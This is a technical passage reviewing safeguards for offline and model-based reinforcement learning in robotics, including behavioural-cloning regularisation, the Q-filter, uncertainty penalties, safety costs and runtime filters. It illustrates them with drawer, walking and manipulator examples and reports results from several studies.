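| Weighting rule | Weight on the two episodes above the impact limit |
|---|---|
| All episodes equal | 20% |
| In proportion to return | 28% |
| Exponential, β = 5 m | 46% |
| Exponential, β = 2 m | 80% |
| Top 20% only | 100% |

Weighting makes the selection gradual, but it still favours harder impacts. The weights can also become extreme. At β = 1 m, episode 10 has a weight of about 490 and episode 1 has a weight of 0.008. Peng and colleagues cap the weights because very large ones can destabilise training.

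Subtracting V(s) leaves the ranking of actions within a state unchanged, but it prevents examples in easy states from dominating training. Reward-weighted regression, an older method that omits this step, scored 406 on the simulated Walker2d robot, compared with 5,813 for AWR. Part of the gap arises because AWR also reuses older data, but removing only V(s) from AWR still noticeably hurt performance.

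AWAC replaces the observed return with the estimate of a critic, a network trained to predict Q(s, a). Its weight is

$$\exp\!\big((Q(s,a)-V(s))/\lambda\big).$$

A critic can learn from old data and combine information across episodes. On HalfCheetah, methods based on observed returns learned about ten times more slowly than critic-based methods. Nair and colleagues also tested AWAC on real robots. In one task, a four-fingered hand moved an object towards the centre of a table for a graded reward based on distances. AWAC improved steadily, while a standard algorithm with an added BC loss improved slowly or not at all. Nair and colleagues acknowledge that the strength of the constraint can be hard to choose.

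AWAC's policy update uses only actions in the dataset, which gives some protection against unfamiliar ones. That protection weakens if the dataset includes imagined rollouts, because they can contain actions that no expert took, and a critic trained on the model's predictions may give those actions the highest weights.

Another drawback of hard filtering is that it discards data. *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen, Zheng and Grover, 2022) compared training on the top 10% of episodes with weighting all of them. On Walker2d recordings of mixed quality, filtering scored 54 and weighting scored 73 with the same regularisation. On some other datasets, filtering did as well or slightly better.

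Low-return episodes remain useful for training the dynamics model. *Learning Visual Feature-Based World Models via Residual Latent Action* (2026) added 8,000 failed attempts to the data for a simulated pushing task. Behavioural cloning fell from 15.1% to 13.6% because it copied the failures, while a policy trained in the learned model improved from an average of 17.3% to 18.5%. That gain is smaller than the variation between runs, but the added failures also made the model less likely to falsely predict success when actions were noisy. An engineer who filters episodes for the policy should therefore keep the rejected ones for the model.

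### Asking for a return beyond the data

Another approach makes the desired return an input to the policy. Training labels every recorded action with the return that followed, and at test time the engineer requests a high return. For a drawer, the request is 1. For walking, the best recorded return is 19 m. If the engineer requests 25 m, the network's response is unpredictable because no training example had a return that high. Nguyen and colleagues found that RvS, a simple method of this kind, could lose much of its performance when asked for a higher return than the data contained.

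Their method, CWBC, adds a BC term for such requests. It takes episodes in the top 5% by return, raises the requested return by a random amount ε so that it exceeds the best in the dataset, and penalises any change in the action:

$$\mathcal C=\mathbb{E}\Big[\mathbf 1[R_\tau>R_{95}]\;\frac{1}{T}\sum_t\big(a_t-\pi(s_t,\omega_t^{\varepsilon})\big)^2\Big].$$

$R_\tau$ is the episode's return, $R_{95}$ is the 95th percentile of returns, T is the episode's length, and $\omega_t^{\varepsilon}$ is the raised request, expressed as an average reward per remaining step. An ambitious request then produces behaviour close to the best recorded. Without the term, performance collapsed at high requests, and a weight of 10 also reduced performance. Weights in between worked well, and Chandra and colleagues found the same pattern for α.

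The regularisation term matters mainly when rewards are dense. On HalfCheetah recordings from a half-trained policy, adding it alone raised the score from 16 to 41, though its effect on Walker2d and Hopper was mixed. It made almost no difference on AntMaze, where a four-legged robot either reaches the goal or does not. Average success over six datasets, two for each of three mazes, was 18.3% without the term and 18.2% with it, while weighting episodes by return raised success to 29.2%. Nguyen and colleagues explain that the target in AntMaze is either 0 or 1, so nobody has to guess which target to request.

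This supports staying close to the data when a task has no natural maximum, but CWBC stays close to the episodes with the highest returns. Of the ten walks, it would keep the policy close to episode 10, which had the hardest impact.

### Letting a critic switch the term off

The Q-filter decides state by state whether the BC term should apply. Nair, McGrew and colleagues (2017), in *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations*, introduced it because a plain BC loss kept their policy from improving much beyond the demonstrations. The filtered loss is

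$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{BC}}=\sum_i \lVert\pi(s_i)-a_i\rVert^2\;\mathbf 1\big[Q(s_i,a_i)>Q(s_i,\pi(s_i))\big].$$

The policy imitates the expert's action $a_i$ only if the critic assigns it a higher value than the policy's own action. As the policy overtakes the expert, the imitation term switches off in more states. In effect, this schedules α automatically without a success label, because the critic can compare graded returns directly.

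Nair and colleagues tested the method on a simulated arm that stacked blocks. With 100 demonstrations, the method stacked three blocks in 99% of attempts, compared with 1% for cloning alone. Removing the filter slowed learning on this task, but on taller stacks, where the arm earned reward for each block, the filter's effect was mixed.

Their critic learned from the same simulator in which they tested the policy, so further practice could correct its mistakes. Further practice in a frozen learned model cannot correct a critic's mistakes in this way. In the drawer example, the model predicts a value of 0.6 for the demonstrated gentle push and 1.0 for a slam. If the policy has begun to slam, the filter compares 0.6 with 1.0 and switches the BC loss off. Raising α does not help, because the filter multiplies the whole term by zero. An unfiltered reverse KL penalty with α = 0.5 would have kept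 the probability of a slam at 0.2%.

The filter thus removes the safeguard wherever the critic overestimates the policy's action, which is where model exploitation occurs. It cannot distinguish a real improvement from a model error. The filter also fails if the critic is accurate but the reward omits force, because a slam then does receive a higher reward. AWAC's weights also depend on the critic, but they change gradually and do not drop to zero as soon as the critic rates another action higher.

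### A higher reward and a worse policy

Samuel and Verma (2026), in *Coupled State-Space Modelling, Control, and Policy Distillation for Hybrid Rigid-Pneumatic Manipulators*, show how far a graded reward can diverge from the intended task. They simulated an arm with three motorised joints and three air-driven bellows. Its tip had to come within 10 mm of a goal and stay there for 20 consecutive steps, which they call settled success.

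They first trained a network to imitate a slower, model-based controller, using DAgger to label the states that the network reached. The best such policy settled at 94.2% of goals without a collision. They then fine-tuned a cloned policy with soft actor-critic, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, after giving a new critic time to train. The reward at each step was

$$r=-\frac{d}{s}-0.01\lVert a\rVert^2-\min(10\,\Phi,20)+10\,[\text{settled}]-100\,[\text{collision or divergence}],$$

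where d is the distance to the goal, s the arm's maximum reach and Φ a measure of how close the arm is to hitting itself.

The average reward rose from −594 to −51 per episode, while settled success fell to 14–15%. Adding a training bonus for staying near the goal lowered success further, to 5–8%. According to Samuel and Verma, this happened because the arm could score well by hovering near the goal and because the critic never became accurate enough to preserve what cloning had taught. Nair and colleagues had seen a similar failure in 2017, when an untrained critic destroyed a cloned policy almost immediately.

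Under the reward formula, hovering near the goal loses few points compared with the total improvement of 543. The arm's segments add up to a reach of roughly 0.36 m, so staying 15 mm from the goal for all 500 steps loses about 21 points, plus the missed bonus of 10. Much of the improvement probably came from avoiding postures close to self-collision, where the penalty can be 20 points per step. A method that kept the episodes with the highest returns could therefore have favoured hovering over settling.

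Model exploitation cannot explain this result, because Samuel and Verma trained and tested the policy in the same simulator. They noticed the failure only because they had defined success separately from the reward. Their definition is also a matter of convention, since with a tolerance of 20 mm, an arm that hovered 15 mm away would have counted as successful. For a task such as smooth driving, an engineer might have only the reward to judge by, and would have seen a large improvement.

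Samuel and Verma did not add a BC term during fine-tuning. They name TD3+BC as the proper test and leave it open.

### What a fixed expert offers and costs

A BC term with a fixed target needs no success label. The term in *Dream to Remember* also uses no return or critic, and it needs no second network, because the frozen policy reproduces its original behaviour when given ordinary random noise. The success classifier supplies only the reward, so a designer could replace it with a measure of speed without changing the BC term.

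The walking example shows what this costs. Suppose the expert walks at an average of 1.2 m/s with a standard deviation σ of 0.1 m/s, and treat speed as the action. Each extra metre per second adds k = 10 m to the return over ten seconds. With the KL penalty for two Gaussians of equal spread, the policy maximises

$$k\,d-\alpha\,\frac{d^2}{2\sigma^2},\qquad\text{so}\qquad d=\frac{k\sigma^2}{\alpha},$$

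where d is the increase in speed over the expert's. With α = 1, the policy walks at 1.3 m/s and covers 13 m, like episode 6, whose impact was 1.8 times the robot's weight. Selecting the top 20% would have reached 18 m, but with impacts above the limit. The penalty provides the stopping point that the graded reward lacks. If the learned model doubled the benefit of speed by mistake, the policy would walk at 1.4 m/s, still within the range of the gentler episodes.

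The engineer still has to choose α. At α = 0.2 the speed rises to 1.7 m/s, as in episode 9, where the impact exceeded the limit. The engineer could tell that this weight is too small only by measuring the impact.

A fixed expert also blocks safe improvements. Suppose the robot could walk at 1.8 m/s with soft landings, using a gait the expert never showed. It would cover 6 m more than the expert, but at α = 1 the penalty for the difference in speed alone would be 18, so the policy would not adopt the gait.

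## Other safeguards and how they combine with the term

The BC term discourages actions that the expert would rarely take, whether or not they are dangerous. Other safeguards change the model, the reward or the commands that reach the robot. Most address only one of the two causes of unsafe behaviour, model error and an incomplete reward.

### Penalties for model uncertainty

An uncertainty penalty lowers the imagined reward where the model's predictions are unreliable. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, train several dynamics models on the same recordings and change the reward to

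$$\tilde r(s,a)=\hat r(s,a)-\lambda\,u(s,a),$$

where u is the largest spread that any of the models predicts for the next state. They proved that if the penalty is large enough to cover the effect of the model's errors, the penalised return in the model cannot exceed the real return. Kidambi, Rajeswaran and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, draw a hard boundary instead. When the models' predictions for an action differ by more than a threshold, the imagined rollout ends with a large negative reward.

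Both methods need only the recordings, not an expert or safety labels. In the earlier example with 90 familiar and 10 unfamiliar pushes, all equally good, an optimiser chose an unfamiliar push about 98% of the time. A penalty of λ times the standard deviation of each estimate's error reduces that share to 68% at λ = 1, 17% at λ = 2 and 2% at λ = 3. Real penalties work less well, because the size of the errors must also be estimated and the models can make the same mistake.

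Li, Krause and Hutter (2025) used no such penalty in *Robotic World Model*. They trained walking policies for a four-legged robot, ANYmal D, and a humanoid, Unitree G1, on imagined rollouts of 100 steps while updating the model with data from one simulated robot. The finished policies worked on the real robots without further training. Early in training, however, the policy exploited small model errors, so the predicted reward exceeded the true reward. The simulated robot failed more than 20 times on average during training, so Li and colleagues considered the process too dangerous to run on hardware.

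Their follow-up, *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work on Real Robots* (2025), estimates the model's uncertainty along long rollouts and adds a penalty like MOPO's to PPO. The policies were trained entirely from existing recordings and ran on a real four-legged robot and humanoid. They outperformed policies trained with the same kind of model but without the penalty.

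### Violent actions that the model predicts correctly

An uncertainty penalty depends on how well the model predicts an action's outcome, not on how much damage the action does. Chandra and colleagues' model learned from recordings of play, in which a person might push the drawer hard many times. Several models trained on those recordings would all correctly predict that a hard push closes the drawer, so the penalty would be close to zero and the slam would keep nearly all its reward.

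The BC term may still discourage the slam, because its reference policy learned from separate expert demonstrations, in which hard pushes may be rare.

The uncertainty penalty is more useful away from the demonstrated paths, where the reference policy is unreliable, because it discourages the trained policy from entering those states.

In the three-push example, with reverse KL and α = 0.05, the policy slams 64.6% of the time. If the slam's predicted value of 1.0 comes from a model error and an uncertainty penalty lowers only that value, to 0.4, the slam's share falls to about 0.001% and the firm push's share rises to 45%. Without that penalty, a BC term strong enough to suppress the slam would also hold back the firm push. But if the model predicts the slam correctly, the uncertainty penalty is zero and the slam's share stays at 64.6%. Adding an uncertainty penalty therefore doesn't make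 it safe to lower α unless another safeguard limits force.

### Ending imagined episodes at a fall

Li and colleagues also trained their model to predict falls. A real or simulated episode ends when the robot's body touches the ground, and an imagined one ends when the model predicts this contact. The policy then receives no reward for the remaining steps. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99 and a reward of one point per step, a full 100-step rollout has a discounted total of about 63 points, and one that ends in a fall after 20 steps has a total of about 18.

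Ending an episode when the model predicts a fall discourages falling even if the reward function has no term for it. The model needs recordings of falls, which Li and colleagues collected in simulation. The safeguard can't prevent falls that the model fails to predict, and the simulated robot's 20 or more failures happened with it in place. It also doesn't discourage damage from events that don't end an episode, such as hard footfalls.

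Ending a rollout early discourages falling only if the policy would have gained reward by continuing. If most steps lose points, as in Samuel and Verma's reward, falling early can be worth more than continuing. The drawer task has a similar problem. A designer could end the rollout when the predicted force exceeds a limit, but if success also ends the rollout, as in *Dream to Remember*, the policy would lose nothing by slamming the drawer. The designer would also have to withhold the reward for closing it.

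### Retraining the model on real failures

Retraining the dynamics model corrects its errors rather than keeping the policy away from them. The engineer runs the current policy on the robot, adds the attempts to the model's training data, retrains the model, and then trains the policy again inside it. Failed attempts are the most useful data to add because demonstrations rarely include them.

Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *VLAW*, measured how adding the policy's own attempts to the training data affected a video model of a Franka arm. They replayed 50 recorded interactions in the model, 20 of which had failed in reality. After training on expert data, the model predicted success for 11 of the 20 failures. With the policy's attempts added, it did so for only one. It also wrongly predicted failure for four of the 30 real successes, up from two.

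In *World-VLA-Loop*, Liu, Bai and colleagues (2026) found that near-misses are especially informative training data. The model's videos showed the correct outcome for 90% of test sequences from a real robot when the training data included near-misses, compared with 54% when it didn't.

More accurate models led to better policies:

| Study and task | Real or simulated attempts added | Success before | Success after |
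|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *WMPO*: four simulated tasks | 128 | 33.6% | 47.1% |
| The same four tasks | 1,280 | 33.6% | 57.6% |
| The same study: inserting a part on a real robot | 128 | 53% | 70% |
| Liu and colleagues: placing a real cup | Two rounds | 13.3% | 50.0% |
| Liu and colleagues: pushing a real cube | Two rounds | 26.7% | 53.3% |

Guo and colleagues report an average gain of 39.2 percentage points on five groups of real tasks, after two rounds of 50 attempts per group. This was 11.6 points more than they gained by imitating only the real successes. The other real-robot rates come from 30 attempts each. The increase from 53% to 70% is five extra successes, which could be due to chance. Chance is much less likely to explain the cup result.

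One round of policy training may not be enough. After the first round, Liu and colleagues' policy had learned to move in front of the cube instead of pushing it, because the model did not accurately predict the result of that movement. They added the policy's attempts to the data, and the next policy pushed the cube more precisely. Each round started again from the original clone, so the earlier behaviour could not carry over.

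The three studies differ in how closely they keep the policy to earlier behaviour. Guo and colleagues trained the policy to imitate successful attempts, both real and imagined, and interpreted this as approximating reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. Zhu and colleagues removed the KL penalty to save memory and encourage new behaviour. When their base policy missed the peg in a simulated insertion task, it kept pressing the part against the peg until time ran out. With training, the policy learned to lift the part, realign it and try again. This recovery is probably gentler than continued pressing, and a strong BC term might have suppressed it because the demonstrations contained no collisions.

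Retraining requires the robot to fail, which could damage it. A large α in the first round would keep those failures close to familiar behaviour, and the engineer could lower α as the model improves. Retraining also doesn't fix an incomplete reward, and none of the three studies measured force.

### A separate cost for unsafe contact

*SafeDojo* (2026) adds a safety cost to training in a learned video model. A small network takes the current latent state and the next eight actions, and estimates the probability at each step that the robot will touch an obstacle. A rollout's cost, c, is the average of its 16 highest probabilities.

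The policy is then trained to earn a high reward while keeping the average cost below 0.2. For each starting scene, the method compares 16 rollouts and calculates how far each one's reward and cost lie from the group average, in standard deviations. If these scores are $A^r$ and $A^c$, the update favours rollouts with a high value of

$$A^r-\eta A^c,\qquad \eta\leftarrow\max\{0,\;\eta+0.05\,(\bar c-0.2)\}.$$

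The multiplier η rises when the average cost $\bar c$ is above the limit and falls when it is below. An average cost of 0.4 adds only 0.01 to η per update, and training lasts 20 to 100 updates, so the starting value matters. On one simulated task, the rate of safe success was 38% when η started at 0.1, 58% at 0.2 and 26% at 0.6.

The contact predictor has to be trained on examples of collisions. *SafeDojo* took these from simulation, so no real robot had to collide with anything to provide them. It used 1,500 simulated trajectories for each group of tasks, half of them with collisions, and added 50 collision-free demonstrations for each real task.

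The simulated results below are averages over 16 tasks with obstacles near the target. In the real trials, Franka arms attempted each of five tasks ten times, with a box in the way. A success counts as safe only if the robot never touches the obstacle.

| Method | Simulation: success | Simulation: safe success | Real: successes in 50 | Real: safe successes in 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 52.1% | 39.0% | 10 | 5 |
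| WMPO, no safety cost | 60.6% | 44.9% | 26 | 9 |
| WoVR, no safety cost | 50.6% | 37.6% | 33 | 11 |
| SafeVLA, cost limit but no learned dynamics model | 54.3% | 45.0% | 20 | 18 |
| *SafeDojo* | 64.5% | 53.3% | 38 | 35 |

The real trials give direct evidence that an incomplete reward can lead to unsafe behaviour on hardware. Training with WMPO or WoVR more than doubled the number of successes, but most of the additional ones involved contact with the box. Unsafe successes rose from 5 with imitation to 17 with WMPO and 22 with WoVR, while *SafeDojo* had 3. With 50 trials per method, chance is unlikely to explain these differences.

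The advantage was smaller in unfamiliar scenes. When the obstacles were elsewhere along the robot's path, *SafeDojo* had a safe success rate of 49.6% in simulation and SafeVLA had 49.5%.

*SafeDojo*'s training objective includes a KL penalty towards a reference policy, but the experiments set its weight to zero, so they don't show whether a BC term would have improved safety further. It might have, because the contact labels are binary and, as *SafeDojo* acknowledges, omit force. In the drawer task the gripper has to touch the drawer, so a contact predictor cannot distinguish a gentle push from a slam. Demonstrations of gentle pushes could supply part of the missing information.

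A model that predicts force or torque would allow a more direct penalty. Li and colleagues' model receives joint torques as input and predicts their future values, and the reward subtracts 0.000025 times the sum of their squares. A torque of 40 N·m at one joint lowers the reward by 0.04 per step, while following the commanded forward and sideways velocity adds at most 1. As with any soft penalty, a large enough reward outweighs it, and it is only as reliable as the model's torque predictions.

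### Filters that act while the robot runs

A runtime safety filter checks each action before the robot carries it out, so it can catch mistakes that remain after training. *SafeDojo* tested AEGIS, a filter that uses the geometry of the scene, in simulation. With AEGIS, most of the robot's successes were safe, but total success fell from 52.1% to 32.4%. Safe success also fell, from 39.0% to 28.5%, because the robot completed fewer tasks.

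A latent safety filter uses a learned dynamics model instead, which allows it to work from camera images. Its designer trains a classifier l(z) on recordings with labelled failures, so that l is negative in failure states. A value function V then estimates the lowest value of l that the robot will encounter if it behaves as safely as possible from now on:

$$V(z_t)=\min\big\{l(z_t),\;\max_a V(z_{t+1})\big\}.$$

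If V is negative, failure is unavoidable according to the model. The filter predicts the state the policy's next action would lead to. If V in that state is below a chosen threshold, the filter substitutes the safest available action.

The filter can stop a dangerous action that the reward encourages if the classifier recognises the danger. But the filter relies on the model's predictions, so it can fail when they are wrong. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, tested this with a simulated car that had to avoid obstacles. They trained the dynamics model on 1,500 trajectories, then added a slippery zone where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. Existing filters intervened too late and the car crashed. One of these filters measured disagreement between several predictions, but the disagreement stayed low throughout the scene even though the predictions were wrong. An uncertainty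 penalty during training could fail in the same way.

After each step, their own filter measures the error directly by comparing the latent state that the model predicted with the one inferred from the new camera image. It uses recent errors to set a radius around the next prediction, then judges the action by the lowest value of V within that radius. The radius grows when an error exceeds it and can shrink when errors stay inside it. In the slippery zone, the growing errors made the filter more cautious, and it steered the car away in time. In further tests in simulation and on hardware, the method significantly reduced failures compared with earlier latent filters.

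The method comes with a guarantee about how often errors exceed the radius. Without an upper limit on the radius, the share of such steps differs from its target α₀ by at most

$$\frac{\max(\alpha_0,1-\alpha_0)+\kappa}{T\kappa}$$

after T steps, where κ sets how fast the radius adapts. With a 10% target and κ = 0.05, the share could be as high as 29% after 100 steps, and 11.9% after 1,000. The filter does cap the radius, to avoid considering meaningless states, which weakens the guarantee further. The guarantee also concerns prediction errors, not collisions.

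This filter needs some warning before the danger arrives. The car got that warning by driving through the slippery zone before it reached the obstacle. A gripper approaching a drawer may move exactly as predicted until the impact, so the filter would detect the model's error only afterwards. A BC term acts earlier, by making the policy less likely to choose a fast approach. It could also lead to fewer interventions by the filter, since a policy that stays near its demonstrations should reach fewer states where the model is wrong. However, each intervention may move the robot off the demonstrated paths.

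### When the safeguards conflict

A BC term works against a safety cost if the reference policy is unsafe. Suppose the reference policy slams the drawer half the time, and a slam and a gentle push have the same predicted reward. With reverse KL, lowering the slam's share to 1% requires a cost of

$$\alpha\ln 99$$

per slam, which is 2.3 at α = 0.5 and 4.6 at α = 1. The engineer has to raise the cost in proportion to α merely to cancel the influence of the demonstrations. If the reference policy slams only once in 1,000 attempts, both penalties discourage slamming and there is no conflict.

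Relying on recorded behaviour can also leave a policy without a safe option in a new situation. Cao, Xin and colleagues (2025) argue in *FOSP* that safe policies trained from a fixed dataset depend heavily on it and struggle in unfamiliar scenes. Their method first trains a policy in a learned model without relying on actions outside the recordings, guided by an estimate of the states from which it can still avoid failure. It then fine-tunes the policy with new experience, so the policy can learn safe responses missing from the recordings. This fine-tuning requires further interaction with the environment before the policy is fully prepared for it.

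Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, separate the goals by state. Their method, FOCAL, learns no dynamics model. From recordings of safe and unsafe behaviour, it estimates a reward value $Q_r$ and a hazard value $Q_h$, which is positive if a violation lies ahead. Its main loss for a recorded action a and the policy's action â is

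$$\lVert a-\hat a\rVert^2-\lambda_r Q_r(s,\hat a)\quad\text{or}\quad \lVert a-\hat a\rVert^2+\lambda_h Q_h(s,\hat a).$$

The version on the left applies where safety is still possible, and the version on the right applies where a violation seems unavoidable, so the policy never has to trade reward against hazard in the same state. But both versions keep the BC term. If the gripper in a recording was about to hit the cabinet, the hazard term would favour braking and the BC term would favour the recorded motion.

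Keswani and colleagues compared several methods on 26 simulated tasks, mostly driving, running and navigation. Plain behavioural cloning on the mixed recordings exceeded the cost limit on all 26. BCQ-Lag, which combines a limit on departures from the data with an adjustable cost penalty like *SafeDojo*'s, exceeded it on 25. FOCAL stayed within the limit on every task. These are average costs, so individual episodes may still have exceeded the limit. FOCAL also generates several candidate actions at each step and rejects those with a positive hazard value, so its loss may not fully explain its low costs. The BCQ-Lag result shows that adding a cost penalty to a behaviour constraint does not always keep average cost within the limit.

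In *Nightmare Dreamer*, Oseni, Wang and colleagues use imitation for a different purpose. They train one policy to maximise reward and a second to keep safety costs low while imitating the first. Before each action, the robot predicts the cost of following the reward-seeking policy, and switches to the safe one if that cost exceeds a budget. A discriminator network, trained to tell the two policies' actions apart, measures how closely the second imitates the first. Oseni and colleagues report that the discriminator worked better than a KL penalty or ordinary behavioural cloning, but give no figures for the comparison.

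The complete *Nightmare Dreamer* method kept costs close to zero in simulated tasks where a vehicle had to circle without crossing a boundary. This is little evidence of whether a discriminator would improve BC regularisation towards an expert, because the safe policy in *Nightmare Dreamer* imitates a policy that ignores safety, and only the cost term discourages dangerous actions. In the drawer task, imitating such a policy would encourage slamming the drawer if the reward encouraged it.

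The table compares how the safeguards handle errors that an ensemble of models can detect through disagreement, errors that all the models share, and violent actions whose effects the model predicts correctly.

| Safeguard | Data needed | Error with disagreement | Shared error | Violent action predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC term | Expert demonstrations | Yes, if the expert rarely took the action | Yes, if the expert rarely took the action | Yes, if the expert avoided it |
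| Uncertainty penalty | Ordinary recordings | Yes | No | No |
| Predicted termination | Recorded falls or other failures | Only if the model still predicts the failure | Only if the model still predicts the failure | Yes, if it leads to a labelled failure |
| Retraining | New attempts, including failures | Yes, near the states visited | Yes, near the states visited | No |
| Explicit safety cost | Labels for contact, force or damage | Only if the cost estimate is still correct | Only if the cost estimate is still correct | Yes, if the label reflects the harm |
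| Runtime filter that measures prediction error | Labelled failures and live observations | Yes, if the error appears before the harm | Yes, if the error appears before the harm | Yes, if the classifier recognises the danger |
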